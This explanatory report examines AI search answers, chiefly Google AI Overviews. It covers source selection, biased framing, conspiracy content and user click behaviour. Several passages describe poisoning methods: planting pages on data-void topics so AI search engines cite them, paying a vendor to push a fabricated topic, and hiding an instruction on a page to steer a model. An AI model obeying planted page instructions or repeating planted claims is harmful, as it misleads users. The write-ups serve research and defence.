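The model's training influences the searches it writes. If ChatGPT would have recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. A slant can therefore enter before the system has looked at any pages. Users would find this almost impossible to detect, because every source might be a good answer to a search they never made.

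Some selection also happens when the model writes the answer. In a controlled experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of its answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. The retrieved pages also do not fully determine the text. In the main data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user had not named were not supported by any cited page that named the brand.

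The study did not test AI Overviews, so these numbers may not apply to them. Only 5.6% of the pages that Gemini cited were among Google's top ten results for the model's own searches, even though Gemini uses Google Search. The health overviews cited 44.4% of the top five results for the question as typed. Overviews seem to follow Google's ordinary ranking much more closely. The sequence of steps is similar, though, so retrieval is the first place to look for the cause of a skewed list of sources.

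Website owners have less influence over which sources are chosen than industry advice suggests. Comparing pages within the same website, Chen and Koudas found no reliable benefit from adding lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes or author details. Pages did get more citations when their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask, by about 14% to 15% for each standard deviation increase in the match. People who want to plant false claims can write such pages as well as honest publishers can.

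## Planted and machine-written sources

Someone can try to get a false claim into an AI search answer by publishing it on a web page, without tampering with the model. If the system retrieves the page, the answer may repeat the claim, cite the page, and pass any check of whether its sources support it.

Planting a false claim should be hard on a well-covered topic. A false page about the boiling point of water competes with thousands of correct ones, and any that the system retrieves alongside it will contradict it. A data void, a topic that few pages cover, lacks this protection. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a made-up children's supplement called Ulvexa. When a parent asks whether it is safe, every page the system can find comes from the people promoting it.

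Ordinary search has the same gaps, but a results page full of unfamiliar sites and forum threads looks odd. Guerra and colleagues argue that a fluent answer hides this warning sign. However, a planted page of this kind reaches few people, because they have to search for Ulvexa to see it. The scenario assumes that the parent has already seen Ulvexa praised in an online forum, so those few people may be the ones most inclined to believe the page.

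Guerra and colleagues published one page on each of 56 topics with little existing coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Their material appeared in 31% of the answers, including answers that only listed the link and answers that carried a warning. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the material carried a warning, so about 22% of all answers used or cited it without one. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

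For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. An invented concept is the easiest case because nothing else on the web mentions it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that their other topics "mostly didn't land". The researchers do not claim that anyone can reliably control an arbitrary answer.

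Southern reports that four English-web tools were among those that cited the concept. The study tested only four such tools, so they must include the Google product it calls "Google AI". Neither study gives a rate for AI Overviews, which Google says it tries not to show when a query falls into a data void.

AI systems can also draw on bad sources when nobody has tried to manipulate them. Guerra and colleagues cite research that attributes the Kremlin-linked websites in some chatbots' answers to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, rather than to a campaign to flood the web. If that is right, publishing good material on those topics would help more than tracking down propagandists.

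### Hidden instructions and ordinary marketing

A planted falsehood differs from a prompt injection, which is text on a page that the model wrongly treats as a command. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two imaginary sellers of airline tickets. One puts an instruction on its page for the model to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises a 90% refund after three days but has no intention of paying it. Software can be trained to look for instructions like the first seller's, but nothing in the wording of the refund promise shows that it is false.

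Many companies now pay for generative engine optimization, which is ordinary marketing meant to get their pages cited in AI answers and may involve no false claims. Much of the advice they buy seems to rest on a misleading comparison. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with an FAQ list got 18% more citations than pages without one, but mainly because the websites that AI systems already cited most used such lists more often.

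Marketing is hard to separate from planting, because the same services can promote false claims. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic, and one AI search platform cited the vendor's material within an hour. Because this was a single purchase, it shows that the trade exists but not how often it succeeds. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a real optimization network, points out that operators no longer need their own websites because they can publish through platforms that AI systems already rely on.

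### The case of the supposed 49ers player

In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office - District of Oregon (*Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged With Defrauding Over Two Dozen*, 2026), Love met women through dating apps, posed as a rich man, often a San Francisco 49ers football player, and persuaded them to put money into nonexistent investments. Investigators have identified 26 victims, and financial records show the two men received about $1.3 million.

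That press release doesn't mention AI. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document that makes the connection. Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. Because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player".

Love apparently made use of this. Dupré, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that a deleted Instagram post by Love included screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team. Defector's *daejon love will go down as a scammer for the ages* describes a video in which he shows two such screenshots and says "that's Google, that's not me". The screenshots alone are weak evidence, since prosecutors also accuse him of faking bank balances on his phone, but the court document separately supports the claim that AI systems repeated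 his story.

Nobody has proved the fraud in court. CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that a grand jury has since indicted Love on a conspiracy charge. A brief item by NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026), said his trial was set for December.

Even if every allegation is true, the role of AI Overviews is uncertain. Dupré's headline says Love used "poisoned" overviews, but the quoted passage says only that his posts led to the false answers. It does not name Google, and it does not say that he wrote the posts to produce those answers or that any woman paid because of an AI answer. Prosecutors date the scheme from February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews launched, and describe other deceptions, including video calls with a fake financial adviser. The $1.3 million is therefore the alleged loss from the whole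 scheme, and the share due to AI could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

The case still shows why a lack of sources about a person is dangerous. Presumably almost nobody except Love had written about his football career, so the women who were careful enough to check his claims could end up reading them as Google's own answer. Yet the contrary evidence was easy to find because, as Defector notes, NFL rosters are public.

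### Checking claims as a security task

A system that compared the claim with the roster would have caught the error. Schlichtkrull argues that AI systems need to make such checks routinely, for security as well as quality. He reasons that a false document can steer an AI system as effectively as a hidden command, and that defences that look for commands will miss it. He adds that even human experts are no better than chance at spotting lies from the wording, so the system has to look for outside evidence and examine who is making the claim, as a professional fact-checker would.

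He divides the work into five steps: choosing which claims to check, finding evidence, judging the sources, deciding what to believe, and explaining the decision to the user. The first step matters because checking everything would be slow and expensive.

It makes sense to treat planted sources as a security problem because an attacker can choose the question on which the system is weakest. An accuracy test averages over many questions, so a system with a low average error rate can still be easy to fool.

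Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models on 60 invented documents, including fake charity appeals, bad legal information and advertisements for useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for a user. He then repeated the test after adding a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both.

| What the model received | Share of false documents passed on, average of 19 models |
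|---|---|
| The document alone | 89% |
| With a refutation | 39% |
| With a warning about the source | 15% |
| With both | 5% |

Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4 did best without help and still passed on 62% of the documents.

These results show that models can use a good fact-check, but not that they can produce one. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and the warnings, and they were always right. He reports that the best automated fact-checkers correctly judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. All 60 documents were also false, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, even though a search engine that did so would be useless. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

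He raises other objections himself. An attacker can plant false evidence for the fact-checker to find. Fact-checking may also inherit human prejudice. He cites research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women. A checker that learned from such judgements could silence people who already struggle to be heard.

The most serious difficulty is that fact-checking has the least evidence to draw on in a data void, where false sources are easiest to plant. A search for evidence about Ulvexa would return the promoters' pages again. This is probably why the source warnings are the most promising part of the test. A system can detect that every page about a product comes from one unknown publisher, and display a warning, without establishing whether the product is safe.

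### Machine-written pages among the citations

Language models have made it easy to produce plausible text on topics with little existing coverage, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In May 2026 Allaham and Diakopoulos published *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit of how often AI search engines cite machine-written text. They put 712 questions about US politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. Real users wrote the questions, but the environmental ones came from a 2023 collection written mostly by people in France.

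The four engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers were able to extract the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Pangram rated 3,056 of the extracted pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

The rates for individual engines are not quite comparable with the 16%. ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of everything it cited, including pages that the software couldn't read. If about the same proportion of its pages were readable as in the whole sample, the rate among readable pages would be nearer 10%. The paper also names the environment as the worst topic, but by its own counts health is worst, with 16.3% of cited pages, against 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. Near the end, it overstates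 the 16% as "approximately one in five".

The reliability of these numbers depends on the detector, Pangram. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 texts that people had written before 2022 and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. It flagged none of the human texts and all of the generated ones. With no errors in 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would make around 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages false alarms.

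The detector did much worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, labelling 31% of them human-written. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23% rather than 16%. But some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, so the researchers treat 16% as a lower bound and do not correct it upwards. None of the tests shows how to classify pages that a person drafted and an AI tool polished, which are probably common.

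A machine-written page is not necessarily a bad source. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and their authors may have used AI to help with their English. The audit did not test AI Overviews or check whether any flagged page was accurate. It also made no comparison with ordinary search results, so it can't establish whether AI search engines favour machine-written pages or cite them only because they are common on the web.

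The flagged pages were spread across many websites. The 25 most-cited websites supplied only 2.9% of them, and two-thirds of the websites with any flagged page had just one. A blocklist of notorious sites would therefore remove very few flagged pages.

### When AI answers cite AI text

Many writers fear a loop in which AI systems write false pages, AI search engines repeat them, and people or machines copy those answers into new pages that seem to confirm the original error. Parts of this have certainly happened, since machine-written pages are common and the audit shows that AI search engines cite them. One site with 28 flagged pages, factually.co, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", so some AI answers already cite another AI research service's output.

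In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes being misled while finishing a story for the investigative newsroom ProPublica. He came to think he had missed something major after running into what he calls an "AI-fueled feedback loop" between a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers. One clue was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a doctor's office.

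AI-generated answers can also end up back on the web. Love's social media post contained alleged screenshots of an AI Overview that was itself based on social media posts. It is unknown whether Google then drew on Love's post.

The last step, in which errors multiply until AI answers become less accurate overall, is conjecture. The audit of the four engines covered a single point in time and did not trace any false claim from a machine-written page into an answer. The little evidence on accuracy over time suggests the opposite, since Google's overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two rounds of testing. That is weak reassurance, because Google changed the model between the rounds.

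False agreement is a more immediate worry. A fact-checker, human or automated, normally gains confidence when several pages make the same claim. But if four pages make a claim and three of them are machine-written copies of the first, there is still only one source, and the copies may be worded differently enough to hide the copying.

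## Biased framing in answers whose facts are right

Biased framing in an AI search answer can mislead people even when the sources are independent, honest and correctly summarised. It takes five main forms, none of which requires a false statement. The examples in the table concern an invented town whose council wants to close the high street to cars.

| Form of slant | What the overview contains | Why it misleads |
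|---|---|---|
| Taking a side | "Yes, the council should close the street. It would be quieter and safer." | The benefits are real, but whether they justify the closure is a matter of opinion |
| Leaving out a material fact | "Shops took 8% more during last year's trial closure." | The trial ran in December, when takings always rise |
| False balance | "Doctors say exhaust fumes harm children's lungs, while some drivers say the fumes are harmless." | Both groups do say this, but the evidence is all on the doctors' side |
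| Accepting the query's premise | For "why is the council killing the high street", a list of lost parking spaces and longer bus routes | Each item is accurate, but the answer never asks whether the street is dying |
| Merging disagreement into one voice | "Studies expect more traffic on nearby roads." | One study predicts 2% more and another predicts 40% |

An answer can combine several of these. For instance, an overview that accepts a hostile premise usually has to leave out whatever contradicts it. A model can write a lopsided answer from a politically balanced mix of pages, so none of the five depends on the political leaning of the cited sites.

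Omissions are especially hard to count. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards, presumably things like advice to ask a doctor, in only 11% of the overviews. But not every missing safeguard is a misleading omission, because a question about when babies start to crawl hardly needs a warning.

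### Answers that open with a yes or a no

Framing is easier to measure when an answer takes a side. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", and 33.4% of the resulting AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no. Only 5.6% of the Gemini chatbot's replies did.

Google makes both products, and both received the same questions on the same two days, so a Google model can evidently discuss these subjects without opening with a verdict. It is unclear why the two differ. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's developer interface and gave it no instructions beyond the question, whereas Google customises the model that writes overviews. Google may have tuned that model to answer quickly and directly, which would suit most searches but not these.

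The 33.4% covers only the opening, and some of the questions are so broad that a yes commits the answer to very little, so the figure is not a rate of bias. One question was whether immigration laws should be reformed, and politicians who want opposite reforms could all say yes. Grossman and colleagues also don't report which way the answers leaned, so the result can't show that overviews favour the left or the right. Still, the opening matters more than any other line, because the rest of a long overview is hidden behind the "Show more" button.

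A direct answer can be unbiased. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, "no" is correct, and an overview that reported a range of views would be misleading. One way to tell whether a question calls for a direct answer is to ask whether two people who knew all the relevant facts could still reasonably disagree. They could disagree about whether armies should use robots, because that question, unlike the one about vaccines, depends partly on how much risk to accept and who should be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

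Google can also avoid taking a side by showing no overview. Xu and colleagues found that overviews appear markedly less often on politically sensitive topics. Other samples suggest that Google does this inconsistently. Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 93.8% of their questions about what individual American politicians were known for. Nearly half of the political and news searches in a study by Shir Weinbrand produced one, according to a May 2026 announcement by the ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre on automated decision-making where Weinbrand is a PhD student.

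Withholding an answer can be biased, even though it looks neutral. If Google showed overviews about one party's candidates but not the other's, it would be treating the parties unequally even if every overview were fair. Refusing to answer a settled question is also biased, because it makes the question look open. A user who gets no overview still sees the ordinary search results, which may be worse. The case for withholding is strongest for questions that are almost entirely about values, where an overview adds the least and is most likely to sway the reader.

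### One voice from many sources

An AI overview has one voice, so differences between sources are harder to see than in a list of ten links by ten authors. Aral and colleagues collected 2.8 million results in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers had less variety than ordinary results in every category of query.

Their measure works on short passages. For ordinary results, a passage is the snippet of text under a link. For an overview, it is a sentence or a bullet point. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares every passage with every other:

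variety = average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of passages

Here θ is the angle between two lists of numbers. If two passages mean the same thing, the angle is close to zero, the cosine is close to 1 and the pair adds almost nothing. Unrelated passages have a cosine near zero and add about 1. An overview with three sentences whose pairs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 has a variety of 0.4.

Aral and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because a single writer sounds more uniform than ten. They had a paraphrasing model rewrite a quarter of the sample, both overviews and snippets, in the same style, and the gap grew. It also remained when they switched to a newer model for converting text to numbers.

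The finding is therefore well supported for distance in meaning, but that is a poor measure of disagreement. "The closure would help shops" and "the closure would hurt shops" are on the same subject and share most of their words, so the software is likely to place them close together. An overview that used those two sentences to present both sides could get a low score. A snippet from a tourist guide and another from a planning notice would be far apart without disagreeing about anything.

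Sentences in an answer are also meant to follow from one another, while snippets come from pages written independently. Some gap in variety would therefore exist even if the overview reported every view on the page, and paraphrasing can't remove it. The gap also appears for general knowledge, where many questions have one right answer and more variety wouldn't improve the response. Much of the gap Aral and colleagues measured may exist because overviews stick to the point.

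A better test would list the positions in the source pages and count how many appear in the answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* comes closer, although it tracks kinds of comment rather than positions. It studies Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature for its own forums. Goyal and colleagues gave Reddit Answers 10,000 requests for advice or support, three times each, and compared the answers with the 14.68 million comments in the discussions behind them.

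The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It also favoured formal, directive language over accounts of personal experience. Its rewriting further weakened those accounts by using words like "I" and "my" far less often. A comment such as "I stopped taking it after a week because I couldn't sleep" might become "it can cause insomnia". That may well be true, but the reader can no longer tell that the claim is based on one person's experience.

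A comment may be near the top mainly because early visitors saw it and voted for it, so its prominence is a weak sign of agreement. An answer built from such comments can make a divided community look as if it agrees.

Google's overviews may also hide disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that when a results page showed both an overview and a featured snippet, the two gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases. In those cases, a parent who read only the overview would not have known that Google was showing a different answer further down the page.

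### Conspiracy theories presented as debates

Reporting more disagreement does not always improve an answer. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes an ADM+S Centre study in which some overviews gave space to disagreement that did not deserve it.

The study covered two conspiracy theories. Believers in chemtrails, a theory that dates from the 1990s, think the white trails behind aircraft are part of secret programmes to change the weather or climate. The other theory is about 15-minute cities, a planning idea that puts everyday services close to people's homes. Its believers think a global elite is using the idea to monitor and control residents.

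Parker (2026) reports in *Conspiracy Theories on Google* that the researchers wrote 65 queries about chemtrails and 53 about 15-minute cities, some in general wording and others using expressions from forums where people believe the theories. Software ran every query from Sydney twice a day between 14 and 20 January 2026 and saved the first page of results, which yielded 1,342 overviews. The team picked 80 of these at random and judged whether each ignored the conspiracy theory, mentioned it, debunked it or promoted it.

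None of the sampled overviews on chemtrails promoted the theory, and queries that used believers' terms were more likely to bring up a rebuttal. On 15-minute cities, five of the 40 overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Some put claims about hidden agendas under headings like "criticisms" or "fears", so each sentence accurately reported what critics say.

Five out of 40 overviews is 12.5%, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because each query ran up to 14 times and some of the 40 may be near-copies of one another. The queries were also chosen to probe a conspiracy theory, so the figure is not an estimate for overviews in general.

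The coding is also debatable. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam quote the overview for the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", which they count as reinforcing the conspiracy theory. The overview explained how the two planning ideas overlap, then said that control was where "critics focus their backlash, blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". But sensors and cameras in smart cities do raise ordinary privacy questions, and the user had asked about control. A stricter answer would still have separated reasonable concerns about data from the baseless claim of a plot.

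The difference between the two theories is probably due to their age. Researchers criticised Google in 2015 for giving chemtrail beliefs too much visibility, and the company demoted the problem results. The 15-minute city theory is newer, so Google has had less time to respond, and there may be fewer good rebuttals for the model to find. If this is right, overviews will tend to be weakest on new theories that are still spreading.

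Many of the rebuttals only called a theory "misinformation", which gives a doubtful reader no reason to reject it. In the ordinary results, the conspiratorial queries also brought up YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Parker reports that in 46 sets of chemtrail results, one link led to a 2012 question on the European Parliament's website that listed the theory's main themes. The official answer refuting the theory was behind an easily missed link, so a model that read only the question could easily be misled by it.

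### How far the wording of a query tilts the answer

The study's main finding was that overviews differed notably when a query contained words that suggest belief, as in "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities". Asked about the study, a Google spokesperson came close to conceding this, saying that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". Grossman and colleagues found that small cosmetic edits to a query also change an overview's sources and text. A loaded word, however, can change them in a particular direction.

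The team had encountered the problem of loaded words in earlier work on weather modification. In *Searching for the Truth*, Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2026) built queries ranging from mainstream to oppositional wording. They point out that believers have taken over the word "geoengineering", which also names real research, such as work on cloud seeding. A search engine can't determine from that word alone which meaning a person intends.

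Hu and colleagues found no evidence that AI overviews echoed the slant of a query. They tested 157 baby-care and pregnancy questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as asking whether a food is safe or whether it is unsafe. The topic and type of question stayed the same across versions, and people rather than software judged the tone of the answers. Earlier studies of AI search engines had found that answers did echo the query's slant, but at least one of them had not controlled for topic or question type.

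These results are compatible if a query's wording affects the answer mainly by changing which pages are retrieved. Searches for whether a food is "safe" or "unsafe" in pregnancy probably lead to much the same health websites, which mostly agree. Adding "segregation" to "15-minute city" leads to pages by people who believe the conspiracy theory, because hardly anyone else uses those words together. If so, a slanted query is most dangerous when one camp has its own vocabulary and wrote most of the pages that use it. Nobody has tested this directly on overviews.

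Other AI search products also often give one-sided answers to debate questions. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that Perplexity did so for more than 83% of them, even though its answers were the longest of those tested, and that it worded nearly all of its answers very confidently. Deep research modes, which run many searches and write a long report, were one-sided between 55% and 95% of the time. In one example, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both the pro and con versions of the same debate question. These figures are based on whole answers, so they can't be compared with the share of overviews that open with a yes or a no (33.4%).

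Sometimes the premise of a query is a prejudice. In August 2026 people began sharing overviews for queries from users who claimed to be alone with a member of some group. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, called the responses overtly racist. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, in *“Estoy solo con un musulmán” vs “estoy solo con un judío”* (2026) ("I'm alone with a Muslim" vs "I'm alone with a Jew"), found that Google's advice changed with the group named, for example between an Arab or a Latino and an Israeli or an American.

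Examples that users share online can't show how common such answers are. The slant may be visible only when someone compares two replies, as with Perplexity's gift ideas for boys and girls. Here, a fair answer would have had to reject the premise that a person's religion or nationality is a reason to give advice.

### Three standards of neutrality

Whether an answer is slanted depends on what a neutral one would look like, and researchers disagree about that. Some want balance between opposing sides. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), an experiment on how an unbalanced set of retrieved documents affects answers about public policy, instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side "even-handedly" and, if the question is "genuinely contested", to reflect that balance. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam want answers to reflect the weight of the evidence and to counter false claims with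 facts and arguments. Aral and colleagues want answers to point out where reputable sources differ.

The three give the same result on many questions, but they differ on whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, one of the debate questions from Grossman and colleagues.

An overview that aimed for balance would only give supporters and opponents of restrictions about equal space. That is easy to check, and it protects minority views from a model that is biased against them. However, someone has to decide which camps count. If one of them denies that livestock warm the climate at all, equal space becomes false balance, which is roughly what happened with 15-minute cities.

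An overview written in proportion to the evidence would state that livestock produce a lot of greenhouse gas and that eating less meat would cut emissions. It would then report how well taxes or limits have worked where governments have tried them. This approach is the most informative for the factual half of the question, but it can't settle the other half, because no study can establish how much freedom or farm income is worth giving up for a given cut in emissions. A model that treats the strong evidence about emissions as if it settled the policy question will give a slanted "yes".

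An open answer would say that the effect of livestock on the climate is well established, that experts differ over which measures would work, and that the rest of the argument is about personal choice, farmers' livelihoods and the cost to poorer households. This seems the best of the three approaches for this question, since a reader could disagree with the policy and still find the answer fair. Aral and colleagues require that the sources who disagree be reputable. Without that limit, a model could describe any conspiracy theory as a disagreement. But somebody still has to judge who is reputable, which brings back the problems with credibility scores.

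An open answer also takes more words than a yes or a no, and its first few lines would have to include both the established fact and the main points of dispute.

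## What readers do when an AI answer comes first

An error in an AI overview does no harm until somebody believes it. For that to happen, a searcher has to see the overview, read the part with the error, fail to check it, and then believe it. The chance that an error becomes a false belief is the product of four proportions:

P(false belief) = P(see) × P(read, if seen) × P(not check, if read) × P(believe, if not checked)

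If 90% of searchers saw an overview, 60% of those read the faulty line, 90% of those did not check it, and half of those believed it, about 24% of all searchers would end up with a false belief. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured all four steps in the same people. Multiplying rates from separate studies would be risky, since someone who already trusts Google is probably less likely to check the line and more likely to believe it.

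Seeing an AI overview is the easiest step to measure, because software can record whether one was on the page. Surveys are less reliable because they depend on people noticing and remembering the overview. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, 54% of respondents recalled seeing an AI answer to a search in the previous week (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025).

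Reading is harder to measure because browsing records don't show which parts of an answer people read. An error in the first line will have more readers than one below the "Show more" button, but the records can't distinguish the two cases. Eye-tracking can, and *SearchLog* (2026), which describes a tool for laboratory studies of search, cites an eye-tracking study of AI Overviews from the same year. The large studies use clicks and questionnaires instead. They infer from clicks whether people check an answer, and they measure whether people believe it mostly in laboratory-style experiments.

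### Two weeks without overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install a browser extension on their desktop computer. The extension checked their last 20 days of browsing and excluded people who rarely used the web except for surveys.

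The software randomly assigned the remaining 1,065 people to three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The other 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), was for about 1,500 people, but their pilot suggested that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

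The first two groups made 70,132 searches. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, not counting advertisements.

| Type of search | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

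When an overview appeared, it cut clicks to outside sites by about 38% and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 72%. On searches without an overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved almost identically, so the overviews very likely caused the difference.

The figures have since changed slightly. According to *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), the abstract of a talk Agarwal gave on 2 July, overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%.

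People hardly seemed to miss the overviews. At the end, both groups gave Google average scores of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in each group either had not noticed any change to their search page or were not sure whether they had. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience.

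That conclusion is fair for what the experiment measured, but general questions about two weeks of searching are a coarse measure, and an overview that saved someone ten seconds would probably not affect their responses. Satisfaction also doesn't show that people found correct answers. The experiment did not test this in either group, so it can't establish whether removing the overviews left people better informed.

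The sample is also limited because it contained no phone searches, where an overview can fill the whole screen, and because people who take surveys for money may not search like everyone else.

### Why only overviews at the top made a difference

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these account for almost the whole effect, probably because they take attention away from the first few results. Removing them raised clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.12 to 0.23 per search, with smaller gains for the second and third. When an overview is further down, searchers see other results first and may find a suitable page before they reach it.

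This explanation may well be right, but the experiment can't prove it. Agarwal and Sen assigned people to groups at random, but Google decided where each overview appeared, and it may put overviews lower on the page for some kinds of search than for others.

Among people whose overviews had been removed, the first result got 0.31 clicks per search when the overview would have appeared lower on the page and 0.23 when it would have appeared at the top. These people saw no overview in either case, so the searches themselves must have differed. Perhaps more of the searches in the first group came from people looking for a particular website, who would have ignored an overview anywhere on the page. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to randomly vary where the same overview appears.

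### The exodus from AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group dropped out much faster than people in the other groups. Some uninstalled the extension, although doing so within the two weeks meant losing a bonus payment. Others installed rival extensions that made Google show a page of plain links. Those who stayed to the end rated Google between 2.9 and 3.2 on the questions where the other groups gave it 4.0 or 4.1.

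This suggests that many people will put up with an AI answer above the links but not one that replaces them, though it does not show that they distrusted the answers. Those who stayed reported about as much trust in AI-generated information as the other two groups. The extension also sent every search to AI Mode, even when people only wanted to reach their bank's website, and a sudden, compulsory change is more annoying than a voluntary or gradual one.

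The people who stayed clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. The true gap could be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. But the people who stayed presumably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so they are a poor guide to what everyone would do if Google made it the default.

### Pew's browsing records

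The most quoted figures on clicks are older and come from an observational study. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
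| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Part of this difference could come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and many questions have short answers that need no click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) uses nearly the same categories and reports the same 15%, so it probably analyses the same data. It adjusts statistically for query type and each user's habits, but states that the data still cannot establish cause.

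The experiment found a drop of similar size, which largely answers that objection. However, the two studies found different click rates for searches without an overview. About half of the searches in the experiment led to an outside click, compared with 15% of page visits in Pew's data.

Pew's method may explain much of this gap. Pew knew which pages people had visited but not what had been on their screens, so it ran the searches again between 7 and 17 April and looked for matching links. If a result had dropped off the page by then, Pew would have counted a click on it as leaving Google for another site. The problem is probably worse for links inside the summaries, because a summary's sources change quickly and Pew collected only the first three.

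The widely quoted 1% figure is therefore probably too low. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen say that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38 outside clicks per search, people still opened a cited link only about three times in every 100 searches with an overview.

People seem to overestimate how often they look at sources. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. If a third of users clicked a link in even a quarter of the overviews they saw, the overall rate would be above 8%. People's claims that they verify AI answers on health or politics therefore deserve some scepticism too.

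Survey results for chatbots vary even more. The *Digital News Report 2026* found that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a UK survey for a publishers' association in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

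### Whether fewer clicks mean less checking

In the experiment, about 28 of every 100 searches that produced an overview led to an outside click when the overview was visible, compared with 46 when it was hidden. So the overview prevented a click in about 18 searches, assuming that it rarely prompted one that would not otherwise have happened. In 54 of the 100, the searcher would not have opened an outside page anyway. The 38% drop in clicks therefore doesn't show that checking fell by 38%.

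Most of the 18 lost clicks were probably not attempts to check an answer either. Without an overview, people usually click because they don't have an answer yet, and they often stop after reading one page. When an overview answers first, they don't see the source, including its author, its date and any warnings. Seeing the source can reveal an error even to someone who isn't looking for one. Someone who opened the Facebook post behind the false boxing result might have noticed that it came from a satirical account.

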